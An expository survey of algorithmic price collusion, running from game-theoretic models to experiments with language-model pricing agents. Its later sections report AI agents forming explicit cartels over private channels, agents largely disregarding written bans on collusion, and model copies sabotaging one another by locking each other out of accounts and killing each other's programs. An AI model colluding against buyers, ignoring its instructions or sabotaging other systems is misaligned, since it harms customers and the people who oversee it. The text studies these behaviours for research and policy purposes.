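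To arrange this, a seller with a low cost would have to charge slightly less than one with a high cost. But then a seller with a high cost would pretend to have a low one. It would earn about 4.5 by charging just under 10, but only 1.5 by honestly charging 10, because it would then make the sale only when its rival also had a high cost, and only half the time even then.

The sellers can remove this temptation by requiring a much lower price from anyone who claims to have a low cost. In this example, that price can be no higher than 6, and average profit falls to 2.25 per seller. They could instead allow prices just under 10 and follow them with price wars, but this would reduce their profit by at least as much. Always charging 10 earns more than either scheme because a seller has no reason to lie about a cost that does not affect its price. The customer then pays 10 every time, compared with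 7 on average if prices depend on costs and sellers must be deterred from lying.

Athey and colleagues prove that a rigid price is the best symmetric scheme in a wide range of settings if the sellers are patient enough. In the example, a seller with a low cost could earn 8 by undercutting, instead of 4 from an equal share of the market. If undercutting permanently returns the sellers to the one-shot equilibrium, where average profit is 0.5, they will keep to the rigid price only if their discount factor is at least 4/7, or about 0.57. If they are less patient, the scheme may have to let sellers with low costs charge less.

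A rule that prevents prices from responding to costs could therefore give a cartel the rigid price it would have chosen anyway, without having to detect sellers who lie about their costs. This would matter most when costs are private and the rule fixes prices for a long time. Neither condition fits German petrol well, because wholesale prices are public and a station can raise its price every day at noon and cut it at any time. The theory fits Perth only slightly better, because stations there can choose a new price each day.

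There is some evidence that petrol companies benefit from choosing to change prices less often. Denter reports that Andreoli-Versbach and Franck (2015) found that infrequent, large price changes in the Italian petrol market can work as a commitment that helps companies coordinate. When a company rarely changes its price, rivals have time to see an increase and follow it, and they can be more confident that the company will not reverse it the next day.

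## Committing in advance to a pricing rule

A company that rarely changes its price commits itself to a price. A seller can also commit to a rule for responding to rivals, usually by letting software set its prices. Until the seller changes the software, it can respond only as the rule prescribes. This commitment can change which price is most profitable for its rival, and can raise prices even when neither seller cares about future profit.

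### Matching a rival's price

Suppose again that buyers purchase 10 − p units in total and the product costs nothing to make. Seller A installs software that immediately copies seller B's price. Whatever price B chooses, the two sellers split the market, so B earns p(10 − p)/2. B earns the most, 12.5, by charging the monopoly price of 5. If B cut its price to 4, A's price would fall too, so B would still have only half the market and would earn 12. B therefore charges 5 in its own interest, without an agreement or repeated play.

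A's rule is less stable than B's choice. With B at 5, A would earn 24 by switching off the software and charging 4. If B expects this, B no longer has a reason to charge 5. If both sellers install matching software, any shared price satisfies both rules, so the outcome depends on their starting prices.

The software also has to be fast. Suppose A copies the price that B charged an hour ago. B can then charge 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 in successive hours and repeat the cycle. B is cheaper in five hours out of six and earns about 19 an hour on average, while A earns 3.5, less than the 4.5 it would earn at the competitive price. Buyers gain little from A's slowness, because the lower of the two prices still averages about 4.7.

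### When rivals can read the rule

Matching makes B cooperate only if B knows about it. In *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion*, Salcedo (2016) assumes that each seller can learn its rival's algorithm and occasionally gets a chance to replace its own. A two-day example shows why these assumptions make low prices hard to sustain. Each day, two sellers each choose a high or a low price. They earn 2 each if both prices are high and 1 each if both are low. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 3 and the other earns nothing.

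Seller 1 uses tit for tat, which here means starting with a low price and then copying seller 2's price from the previous day. Seller 2 knows this and chooses its algorithm on the first day. Let μ be the probability that seller 1 can replace its algorithm before the second day.

- If seller 2 starts low, it earns 1 on the first day. On the second day it earns 1 if seller 1 still uses tit for tat and at most 3 otherwise. The total is at most 1 + (1 − μ) + 3μ = 2 + 2μ.
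- If seller 2 starts high and then charges the low price, it earns nothing on the first day. On the second day it earns 3 if seller 1 still uses tit for tat and at least 1 otherwise. The total is at least 3(1 − μ) + μ = 3 − 2μ.

Starting high is better when μ is below 1/4. Seller 1 can therefore get its rival to raise prices just by installing tit for tat, and two sellers who understand this will earn more than if they always charged the low price.

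Salcedo's full model has no last day. Customers arrive at random, and each seller's algorithm sets a price for every customer based on past prices. The argument has three steps:

1. If customers arrive often enough, a seller can install an algorithm that makes cooperation at high prices its rival's best response.
2. If sellers rarely replace their algorithms, a rival that sees this one will go along with it for a long time. Each seller can therefore secure a high profit whenever it gets a chance to choose a new algorithm.
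3. No equilibrium can leave the sellers with much less than they could secure this way. Once both have had a chance to revise, their joint profit is very likely to be close to the monopoly level.

High prices are the only equilibrium outcome in Salcedo's model, whereas in most theories of collusion they are merely possible. But the result requires sellers to commit to their algorithms for an extremely long time. Lamba and Zhuk (2026), in *Supplemental Appendix to Pricing with algorithms*, measure the length of commitment by β, the weight that a seller puts on what happens after the next revision. Salcedo's result holds as β approaches zero. With interest at 5% a year, even a β of 0.5 would mean revising an algorithm about once every 20 years. A seller that revised it five times a year would have a β of about 0.99, and at such values many outcomes are possible, including competitive prices.

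Lamba and Zhuk still expect high prices when revisions are frequent. They consider only equilibria in which a seller chooses its algorithm based on its rival's current algorithm, not on the whole history, because the other equilibria require implausible behaviour. Under this restriction, both sellers in their model with several prices earn more than they would at competitive prices, and at least one eventually earns roughly the monopoly profit or more. In one excluded example, keeping prices competitive after a seller switches to tit for tat involves 13 uses of an always-low algorithm, followed by an irregular mix of always-high and always-low ones. Few sellers would do that, but excluding it is a judgement about plausible behaviour, so the result does not prove that collusion is inevitable.

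The assumption that rivals can read each other's algorithms may be easier to satisfy than it seems. In Lamba and Zhuk's model, an algorithm sets its price based only on the rival's current price, so a rival can work out the rule by trying each price and watching the response. A coarser price grid would make this easier because there would be fewer prices to try.

### Sellers that reprice at different speeds

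A retailer can also commit to a price by being slow to change it. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) collected hourly prices for allergy medicines at five large American online retailers between April 2018 and October 2019. Two retailers could change prices within an hour, one changed them once a day, and two changed them only early on Sunday mornings. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged 28% and 33% more. The two fastest retailers also changed their prices more often in the three days after a weekly retailer had changed its own, which suggests that their software tracks rivals' prices.

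In the model, the two sellers' products differ slightly, so a small price cut wins only some of the rival's customers. Production costs nothing, and a seller that charges p when its rival charges q sells 1 − p + q units. Its most profitable price is (1 + q)/2. If both sellers set prices at the same time, each charges 1 and earns 1.

Suppose one seller must fix its price first and the other can respond at once. The slow seller knows its rival will respond to a price of p by charging (1 + p)/2, so a price increase of 10 cents will raise the rival's price by 5 cents. The slow seller therefore loses fewer customers than it would if the rival's price stayed the same, and its best price rises to 1.5. The fast seller charges 1.25. It always charges the price that is best for it at that moment, so it makes no threat.

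| Timing | Prices | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| Both sellers set prices at the same time | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Fast seller responds halfway through the period | 1.2 (slow) and 1.1 (fast) | 1.08 and 1.21 |
| Fast seller responds at once | 1.5 (slow) and 1.25 (fast) | 1.13 and 1.56 |
| Both follow the rule 1 + q/3 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 1.5 and 1.5 |

The fast seller gains more, but the slow one also earns more than it would if both were equally fast. If the slow seller could respond as quickly as its rival, its commitment would fail and both prices would return to 1. In the second row, buying software that fast would reduce its profit from 1.08 to 1. So in this model, limiting how often sellers may reprice raises prices if the limit slows only one of them.

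In the last row of the table, two fast sellers each commit to a rule. A seller facing the rule 1 + q/3 earns p(2 − 2p/3) when it charges p, and it earns the most at p = 1.5. The rule also responds to a price of 1.5 with 1.5, so when both sellers use it, neither can gain by switching rules alone. Both then charge the monopoly price of 1.5, although neither rule uses past prices or includes a sudden punishment.

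This result also depends on the sellers keeping their rules. If one seller could change its price while the other's stayed at 1.5, it would charge 1.25 and earn 1.56. If both could replace their rules as often as they change their prices, they would return to the competitive price of 1. Brown and MacKay show that, even with full commitment, simple rules like these can support almost any pair of prices, including prices below the competitive level. In their simulations, sellers that adjusted their rules by trial and error mostly ended up with prices above that level.

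Brown and MacKay estimate that differences in pricing technology raise average prices at the five retailers by 5% and reduce the benefit to buyers by 4%. These figures come from fitting the model to the retailers' prices and sales, so they depend on the model being right about why the slow retailers charge more. Differences in shipping costs do not seem to explain the gap, but the slow retailers may also have customers who care less about price.

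### A learning program and a seller that optimises against it

A seller can also commit to an algorithm that keeps learning. An algorithm's regret is the extra profit it would have earned by charging the best single price throughout, given the prices its rival charged. Suppose a rival in the whole-number game charges 5 for 50 rounds and 3 for another 50. The best single price, 2, would have earned 1,600, so an algorithm that earned 1,500 has a regret of 100, or 1 per round. An algorithm is no-regret if its regret per round shrinks towards zero over time, whatever the rival does.

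Under a stricter condition, no swap regret, a seller also could not have gained by replacing every use of one price with another, as in Onger and Foscari's model of market makers. If both sellers meet this condition, prices become competitive. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, by Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, shows that high prices can return if only one seller meets it, which matters for proposals to require by law that pricing algorithms have no swap regret.

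In their main model, buyers purchase one unit in total at any price up to 1, so the monopoly price is 1. The cheaper seller gets every sale, costs are zero, and the competitive price is close to zero. One seller, the learner, uses a no-regret algorithm. The other, the optimiser, chooses a pricing policy that does well against it. The argument starts with an optimiser that doesn't even try to be clever:

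1. The optimiser picks a random price between 0 and 1 in every round. A learner that charges p is then cheaper with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. This is highest at 1/2, so a no-regret learner ends up charging about 1/2 almost all the time.
2. The optimiser's price is below 1/2 in half the rounds, and averages 1/4 in those rounds. It therefore earns 1/8 per round, and the learner earns 1/4. Buyers pay 3/8 on average, although neither seller has tried to raise prices.
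3. An optimiser that looks for a better policy will earn at least 1/8. It can do so only if it charges high prices reasonably often. The learner could have profited by undercutting those prices, so the no-regret guarantee ensures that it also earns a substantial profit.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues calculate that the optimiser's best fixed mix of prices leads to an average price of about 0.74, where the monopoly price is 1. The sellers share the profit about equally. On a very fine price grid, one mix with this result has the optimiser price above p with probability 0.37/p, for any p from 0.37 to 1. The learner then earns 0.37 on average at any price in that range, and a tiny change to the mix makes a price close to 1 the learner's best choice. The learner makes 37% of the sales at that price, and the optimiser makes the rest at lower prices.

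The optimiser's prices do not depend on what the learner does, so they cannot contain a threat. If the learner has no swap regret, neither seller could earn noticeably more in the long run by switching to another algorithm. This conflicts with economists' common view that high prices come either from threats or from a failure to maximise profit. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest widening the definition of algorithmic collusion to cover such cases.

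A ban on programmed threats would not affect the learner, because its algorithm is designed only to increase its own profit. Its behaviour could still be said to work like a threat. When the learner is charging close to 1, the optimiser could charge slightly less and take nearly the whole monopoly profit, instead of 0.37. It doesn't, because the learner would gradually learn to charge less too. Cartea and colleagues described a similar reaction in their market makers as gradual punishment.

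The result depends more on the optimiser's patience than on the learner's commitment. If the optimiser sticks to its fixed mix of prices, the learner can't gain by switching algorithms. But if the optimiser always chooses the price that is most profitable at the moment, it will undercut the learner and the high prices won't last. Prices also become competitive if both sellers use common no-regret methods that favour whatever has earned the most so far, in line with the results of *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*.

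The 74% figure comes from numerical calculations on grids of up to 200 prices. The proof guarantees the optimiser only about 1% of the monopoly profit. In the model, each seller can also see the probabilities with which its rival chooses prices, which real sellers would have to estimate.

### Slower programs and programs that see less

Pricing programs can keep prices high for a long time even if they always reach the competitive price eventually. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) studies sellers that each choose, once at the start, how fast their program learns. Each program has a high and a low price and gradually shifts towards whichever earns more against the rival's current behaviour. The low price always earns more, so both programs eventually charge it, but the sellers count all the profit earned along the way.

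In their numerical example, two sellers earn 8 each if both prices are high and lose 1 each if both are low. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 9 and the other loses 3. Switching to the low price gains a seller 1 if its rival's price is high and 2 if its rival's price is low. As one seller's program moves towards the low price, the other's has more to gain from doing the same, so it moves faster. A seller whose program learns too fast shortens the period in which both earn good profits.

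If both programs start with a 90% chance of charging the high price and the discount rate is 1, the calculated equilibrium learning rate is 0.479. This rate is proportional to the discount rate, so more patient sellers choose programs that learn more slowly. At a discount rate of 5% a year, in the model, the programs in this example would take about 50 years to reach the competitive price. A regulator who checked only the final price would miss the harm from high prices before then.

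Sellers choose slow programs only if cutting to the low price gains more against a low-price rival than against a high-price one. If the opposite is true, both sellers want to learn as fast as possible. In the whole-number game with prices of 5 and 4, cutting from 5 to 4 gains 11.5 against a rival at 5 and 12 against a rival at 4, so this condition just holds. The theorem also requires that a seller lose enough when its rival switches to the low price, and it assumes that sellers cannot change the learning rate later. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues report that sellers near a stable equilibrium prefer to learn faster, so a slow descent might not last if sellers could revise their choice along the way.

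A seller can also limit what information its program receives. The Q-learning programs described earlier mostly lost their high prices when researchers paired them with unfamiliar rivals. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn found the same problem in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), but when they limited a program's input to its own last price, collusion carried over to rivals it had not trained with. They attribute the problem to overfitting, because a program that receives its rival's prices learns to respond to that particular rival's pricing. On a 15-price grid, the limit also reduces the number of situations a program has to learn about from 225 to 15.

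Limiting a pricing program's input to its own last price helps sellers keep prices high, even though the program can then no longer detect and punish a rival's undercutting. A rival that kept learning could therefore take the seller's customers without provoking a response, so the high prices may last only while the rival's program is equally limited or has stopped learning.

### Repricing rules on Amazon

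Most repricing software for small online sellers is much simpler than the programs in these models. On Amazon, sellers of the same product share a page, and most sales go to whichever offer Amazon features, usually the cheapest. A seller typically tells the software how far to undercut rivals and sets a minimum price. Some software also resets the price to a chosen maximum when it reaches the minimum.

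Leon Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* studies Amazon sellers who adopted these rules. Repricing software made their markets more competitive at first. Sellers who started using it cut their own prices by about 17%, and market prices fell by about 10%. But where a seller later adopted a resetting rule and had fewer than six serious competitors, market prices eventually rose by 11.4%.

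The resetting rule works because an undercutting rule follows prices up as well as down. Suppose two sellers take turns setting whole-number prices, and buyers again purchase 10 − p units. Both undercut by 1, but one resets to 8 instead of going below 3. After a reset, the other seller jumps from 3 to 7, just below the new price. The sellers then cut to 6, 5, 4 and 3, and the cycle repeats. On average, the resetting seller earns 8 per turn and the other about 14.7, compared with 4.5 each at the competitive price.

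A seller facing an undercutting rule has little choice but to cycle its price. If it held its price constant, the other seller would always be cheaper and take every sale. Musolff proves that when one seller uses an undercutting rule and the other uses a resetting rule, all equilibria produce the same price path. In the model, the average price over the cycle is the monopoly price. The undercutting seller could break the cycle by refusing to follow an increase, but a standard undercutting rule does not give it that option.

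The evidence for the rise in prices is stronger than the evidence for the monopoly prediction. Cycles were still rare in Musolff's data, even among products where at least one seller used repricing software. The prediction also assumes that sellers keep choosing from the same few rules, but a software company could offer a new rule that exploits predictable resets.

Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) recreated this kind of software in a laboratory in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*. Participants chose a starting price, a pricing rule for when they had the sale and another for when they had lost it. The rules then competed for 50 periods, and participants could not change them until the next game. Average prices were highest when the software offered a ready-made tit-for-tat rule. Most of the increase came from participants starting at higher prices and choosing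 more lenient rules.

The software in this experiment also did not let participants' rules refer to the period number, an option that would have helped buyers. In a game with a known last period, sellers have a reason to undercut in that period, when nobody can retaliate. If both expect this, they have a reason to undercut in the period before, and so on back to the start. Without access to the period number, nobody could plan a price cut for the end, so every price from 2 to 10 could be an equilibrium.

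## Prices set by language model agents

A seller who uses a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can describe the goal in ordinary words and let the model set prices, without having to choose a rule as rule-based software requires. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the companies that have adopted generative AI for pricing.

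### From a prompt to a price

A language model writes text in response to other text, called a prompt. To turn it into a pricing agent, a program sends it a new prompt every period and takes the price from its answer. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, each prompt contained:

- an instruction to maximise profit in the long run
- the cost of a unit, and a price that no customer would exceed
- both sellers' prices in the last 100 periods, with the agent's own sales and profits
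- the plans and insights that the model had written down in the previous period.

The model then explained its reasoning, wrote new notes and set a price. The prompt did not give the demand formula, suggest collusion or reveal that the rival was also a program.

The notes matter because the model does not change between periods. Unlike a Q-learning program, which stores what it has learned in a table, a language model agent can carry information forward only through the text in its next prompt. When Fish and colleagues had GPT-4 set prices without a competitor, it settled on the monopoly price in all 12 runs with notes, but in only six of 12 when they erased the notes after every period.

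A Q-learning program starts with no knowledge of the market, but a language model has already trained on a vast amount of text and can usually predict, before seeing any sales, that a lower price will sell more. Starting with this knowledge, Fish and colleagues' agents reached high prices within 300 periods, or 12.5 days at one price an hour, compared with about 97 years for Calvano and colleagues' programs.

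### Two wordings of the same goal

Fish and colleagues used Calvano and colleagues' market, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.92. Two GPT-4 agents competed for 300 periods and could communicate only through their prices. Both agents had prompt P1 in 21 runs and prompt P2 in another 21.

Both prompts made long-run profit the top priority and told the agent to explore different strategies. P1 added the words "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". P2 instead allowed risky or aggressive experiments and included the words "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

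Agents charged more than the competitive price with both prompts. Over the last 50 periods, P2 agents charged 1.69 on average, 15% above the competitive price, for a collusion index of 0.48. P1 agents charged substantially more, sometimes more than the monopoly price, and earned joint profits close to the monopoly level. Fish and colleagues call this "algorithmic collusion" in the broad sense that does not require threats.

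When the researchers asked new agents whether undercutting usually increases sales, all 20 answers were yes with either prompt, so P2 agents' lower prices did not come from knowing more about demand. The prompts differ in several phrases, and the experiment cannot show which one caused the difference in price. The effect of changing a prompt is also hard to predict. When Fish and colleagues rewrote P2 to say that earlier profit is better than later profit, which in theory should make collusion harder, the average price stayed at 1.69 and the agents' notes mentioned price wars more often.

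The problem persisted with a newer model. In February 2026, two agents using GPT-5.2 and P1 charged 1.79 on average. Their average profit gain was 43%, about half what two sellers would gain if both charged around that price, so prices must have differed widely between runs or between the two sellers.

### Are the agents afraid of a price war?

Fish and colleagues went back to early periods of their finished runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. They also erased its insights, in case these contradicted the new plan. The agent's next price was 0.039 higher on average than in the original run. When the sentence was about undercutting instead, the price was 0.038 lower. Erasing the insights cannot explain both results, so the agents were responding to the content of the sentences.

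This is good evidence that written plans affect prices, but their effect explains only part of the price level. The changes are small compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war.

The evidence that agents punish price cuts is weaker. After a rival lowered its price by 10 cents, P1 agents lowered theirs by about 1 cent in the next period, and P2 agents by about a fifth of a cent. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with rewards and punishments. However, the demand formula implies that a seller who set prices only to maximize current-period profit, not to punish, would have cut its price by about 4 cents. The agents' average cuts were smaller than that, though the averages could hide a few harsh responses.

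### Four models in one market

Competing sellers may use models from different companies rather than two copies of GPT-4. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, therefore put four sellers in a version of the same market and varied which models set their prices: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash. Each was its provider's cheapest model, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum.

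Lee tested four models in eleven mixes of four sellers. Four mixes used a single model each, six had two sellers from each of two models, and one had a seller from each model. Lee ran each mix 20 times, for 200 periods each time. The agents could not communicate, and they could set any price from 0 to 5. Their prompt was a shortened version of P1 that included the last 20 periods of prices and up to 80 words of their own notes. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

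The table shows averages over the last 50 periods. Lee's main index is profit gain, the measure Calvano and colleagues used. The buyers' score is 1 if buyers are as well off as at the competitive price and 0 if they are as badly off as at the monopoly price. A run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of those 50 periods.

| Models | Average price | Profit gain | Settled runs (of 20) | Buyers' score |
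|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini only | 2.29 | 72% | 19 | −0.19 |
| Claude only | 1.91 | 79% | 19 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek only | 1.51 | 24% | 14 | 0.76 |
| GPT only | 2.62 | −15% | 0 | −0.11 |
| Gemini and Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 | −0.01 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 14 | 0.32 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 16 | 0.69 |
| Gemini and GPT | 2.06 | 35% | 1 | 0.15 |
| Claude and GPT | 1.55 | −4% | 3 | 0.85 |
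| GPT and DeepSeek | 1.55 | −11% | 2 | 0.91 |
| All four | 1.41 | 2% | 5 | 0.94 |

Sellers with the same instructions set very different prices depending on the model. Claude sellers usually agreed on a price between 1.75 and 2.25 within 15 periods. Half of the DeepSeek markets ended near the competitive price after a series of one-cent cuts. GPT sellers lost profit by charging too much, and in 14 of their 20 runs prices drifted far above the monopoly level. Buyers in those runs were worse off than under a monopoly, though the sellers' low profits could be mistaken for a sign of competition.

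Gemini markets had a similar problem. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00, and in four runs they all stayed there, earning less than half of what they would have earned at the competitive price. In their notes, the sellers called this a stable cooperative equilibrium, but the price they had coordinated on was bad for them as well as for buyers.

Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The average profit gain was 31% in mixed markets and 40% in uniform ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sellers did better than the average of the corresponding uniform markets when Gemini was paired with Claude or DeepSeek, and worse when Claude was paired with DeepSeek or GPT, but none of these differences is statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The market with all four models was much more competitive than the average uniform market, but after the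 same correction the difference is significant in only one of Lee's two tests.

GPT also makes the effect of diversity hard to isolate. Prices settled in only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT sellers, compared with 102 of the 120 without them. Lee did not test three models together without GPT, so the low prices in the four-model market could be due to GPT's constant price changes rather than the number of different models.

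### Who gained from Gemini's high prices

Gemini's opening price was higher than any other model's average, and prices in its markets usually stopped falling sooner. DeepSeek gained the most from this. Its profit gain was 24% when all four sellers used DeepSeek and 87% when two of its rivals used Gemini. The Gemini sellers in that market gained only 59%, less than when all four sellers used Gemini. The DeepSeek sellers won more customers by charging 1.79 on average, compared with 1.85 for the Gemini sellers.

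Across the six pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Lee reports the same order in the market with all four, although Claude's profit gain there (16%) was higher than DeepSeek's (12%). Between Gemini and Claude, 14 of the 20 runs ended in a tie, so the exact ranking matters less than the disadvantage of keeping prices high for the benefit of others.

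Lee compares this to price leadership, in which one firm keeps its price high and the others sell more by charging slightly less. The comparison fits how profits were divided better than how prices formed. Gemini started far above the monopoly price, and prices across the market fell from there instead of following Gemini's price up from a competitive level.

The leader also did little to defend the price. After period 30, when a rival newly undercut a Gemini seller, that seller lowered its own price in the next period only 22% of the time. For Claude sellers, the figure was 18%. Each seller earns 0.20 per period at the monopoly price, but one that cut to 1.50 while the others kept their prices would earn 0.34. The high prices therefore seem to have lasted mainly because the agents stopped trying large cuts, similar to what happens when exploration fades in Q-learning programs.

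### Agents with a private channel

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes pricing games in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they started to collude almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had formed a cartel with explicitly agreed minimum prices.

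When the agents had no direct channel, they watched a public board of listings and matched each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but identical prices are not enough to show it, because sellers with identical costs and products would also charge the same price if they competed as hard as possible. The account omits the price levels and the number of games the researchers ran, so it is better evidence of what agents do with a private channel than without one.

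The same account describes sabotage in an experiment unrelated to prices. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same software in a different programming language, without knowing about the others. They locked each other out of accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs. Some runs ended in a truce, including 98% of those with Claude Mythos 5. The copies' instructions conflicted from the start, whereas sellers can all gain by keeping prices high.

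Other simulations have produced agreements. Tangermann reports in *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* that Claude formed a cartel when it ran a vending machine business against competitors.

### Does a shared model act as a restriction?

Sharing a model does not strictly restrict sellers, since they can still charge any price, but it can narrow the range of prices they choose. In Lee's experiment, all 220 Gemini sellers opened at 3.00 and all 220 Claude sellers opened at 2.50, so sellers using the same model started at a common price without having to search for one.

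However, identical behaviour does not always help the group. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all chose the same strategy and then stopped cooperating at the same time, which ruined their earnings. Lee's GPT sellers also shared a model and never settled. A model's tendencies therefore seem to matter more than whether rivals share it.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, reach a similar result for model size. They ran each setting with two sellers ten times, for up to 1,000 periods. Two copies of a larger version of the open model DeepSeek-R1 charged 22% more than the competitive price, and the larger version paired with a smaller one charged 21% more. But pairing the larger version with a Q-learning program reduced the markup to between 2% and 8%.

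Models may also restrict themselves by preferring round numbers. In several of Keppo and colleagues' example runs, sellers settled at or very near multiples of five cents, although finer prices were available. If this is common, it would make the price grid coarser in practice, much as Nasdaq dealers did by avoiding odd eighths. None of these experiments tests whether a preference for round numbers raises prices.

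### Instructions as restrictions

Instructions can rule out moves more directly, although nothing forces the model to follow them. P1's warning against unprofitable actions may discourage an agent from trying the price cuts it needs to learn what undercutting earns. Sellers could easily end up with the same wording, because people share custom versions of ChatGPT on OpenAI's platform, including some for pricing.

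When Fish and colleagues put a P1 agent against a P2 agent, both still charged more than the competitive price. The P2 agent charged less than the P1 agent and earned more, and the P1 agent charged less than it did against another P1 agent. The wording that leads to the highest prices therefore works best for sellers when all of them use it.

An instruction can also forbid collusion. Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5 mini agents to avoid it, without saying how, and the average price in markets with two patient sellers fell from 2.31 to 1.04. Each unit cost 1, so the agents gave up almost all their profit and charged far less than the competitive price of about 1.47. Such a ban would help buyers, but few sellers would keep using it. The result comes from only five runs.

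A written ban worked much less well in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). Two sellers chose how much to produce of two goods, and could collude by each specialising in one. The researchers rated this division of the market from 0 to 4. Across 90 runs per condition, with several models including GPT-5 mini, the average rating was 3.10 without any rule and 3.02 with a written ban. It fell to 1.82 when a monitoring program imposed fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit.

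The two experiments use different games and different wording, so they do not show whether models generally obey or ignore such bans. The results on fines also need caution, because the monitor looked for specialisation and market concentration, the same things Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used to measure collusion. The agents clearly responded to the penalties, but the main results do not show whether buyers paid less. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *AI and collusion* (2026) still suggests that businesses consider testing different prompt wordings and adding explicit instructions against collusion. Testing seems the safer part of that advice, because it would show whether an instruction works with the seller's own model.

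### Rules set by the marketplace

A marketplace has more control over what agents can see and send. Anthropic's games compare agents with and without a private channel, but the published account gives no prices for either. Keppo and colleagues varied what sellers could see and measured the prices they charged. The average price was 1.80 when both sellers saw each other's past prices and 1.57, or 7% above the competitive price, when only one saw the other's.

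In one of those runs, the seller without this information stayed at 1.60 and did not respond to its rival's attempts to raise the price. The rival then settled at 1.55 to win more customers. But with GPT-5 mini, the same change only reduced prices from 57% to 42% above the competitive level. Neither test shows what would happen if a marketplace hid prices from every seller, because one of the two sellers always kept its access.

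None of these experiments compares prices under different price steps, repricing schedules or limits on the kinds of offer agents can make. The price-grid results from Q-learning cannot substitute for such comparisons, because they depend partly on the size of each program's table, and language models have no such table.

### How much simulated markets can show

Real markets often have more sellers than these simulations, and their costs, products and customers keep changing. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, prices fell from 36% above the competitive level with three sellers to 11% with four and 3% with five. But Lee's four Claude sellers charged about 44% more than the competitive price, so the number of sellers needed to restore competition seems to depend on the model.

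Changing demand is a more serious problem for the experiments. Fish and colleagues added random shocks to demand and still found high prices with both prompts. But the shocks moved the competitive and monopoly prices by less than 0.1%. The sellers could also still see each other's prices, so the test does not cover Ivaldi and colleagues' harder case, in which rivals' prices are hidden.

Fixed conditions may matter even more in Lee's markets, where many sellers stopped changing their prices after about 30 periods. In a real market, a rise in costs would give them a reason to change prices again. They might then undercut each other, or they might all move to another high price. Running the same agents with changing costs and new competitors would help show which they would do.

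Some of the simplifications may understate the danger, since most of these experiments removed ways to communicate that real agents may have. The size of the effect in practice remains unknown. Keppo and colleagues note that companies started using language models for pricing too recently for much public data to exist. For now, comparisons within the same simulated market are more informative than the price levels, though these comparisons can quickly become outdated. Lee expects the ranking of the four models to change as providers replace them.

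## Restrictions that make collusion harder

A restriction can also protect buyers. It should keep prices down if it leaves undercutting profitable but takes away a seller's means of retaliating or of arranging a high price. Such a restriction can apply to the pricing algorithm, the data it receives, or the market's rules.

### Programs that cannot wait for a reward

One price dominates another if it earns a seller more whatever the rival charges. In Calvano and colleagues' market, the two highest of the 15 available prices are 1.97 and 1.93. Cutting from 1.97 to 1.93 raises a seller's profit from 0.336 to 0.356 if the rival charges 1.97, and from 0.091 to 0.101 if the rival charges 1.43, the lowest available price. The cut also raises profit at every rival price in between, so 1.93 dominates 1.97.

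*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) turns this idea into a condition on learning programs. It calls a price δ-dominated if some other price would have earned strictly more in all but a share δ of the rounds so far. (This δ is not the discount factor.) With δ at 1%, for example, a price is δ-dominated after 10,000 rounds if some other price would have earned strictly more in at least 9,900 of them. A program is domination-avoiding if it almost stops charging such prices. Formally, for any share ε, however small, there must be a δ such that the program eventually charges δ-dominated prices in at most a share ε of rounds, whatever its rivals do.

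Nisan and Zerah prove that two such programs almost always end up within two price steps of the competitive price. The sellers must be identical, demand must follow the logit formula, and the grid must include prices on both sides of the competitive price. On Calvano and colleagues' grid, this means a price of at most 1.55 and a collusion index of at most 0.17, compared with 0.67 for Q-learning. The proof removes prices one at a time:

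1. Since 1.93 earns more than 1.97 in every round, both sellers almost stop charging 1.97.
2. Against a rival that charges 1.93 or less, the next price down earns more than 1.93. So 1.93 can do as well only in the rare rounds when the rival returns to 1.97. It becomes δ-dominated too, and both sellers abandon it.
3. The same argument removes each price below, until cutting by one more step no longer always pays. This happens close to the competitive price.
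4. A matching argument removes prices that are too low, starting from the bottom of the grid.

The class includes many standard learning methods, and its members may remember past prices. It excludes Q-learning, because a Q-learning program also counts later profit and can therefore learn to give up an immediate gain to avoid a price war. Since members of the class ignore later profit, no threat of later losses can deter a seller using one from undercutting.

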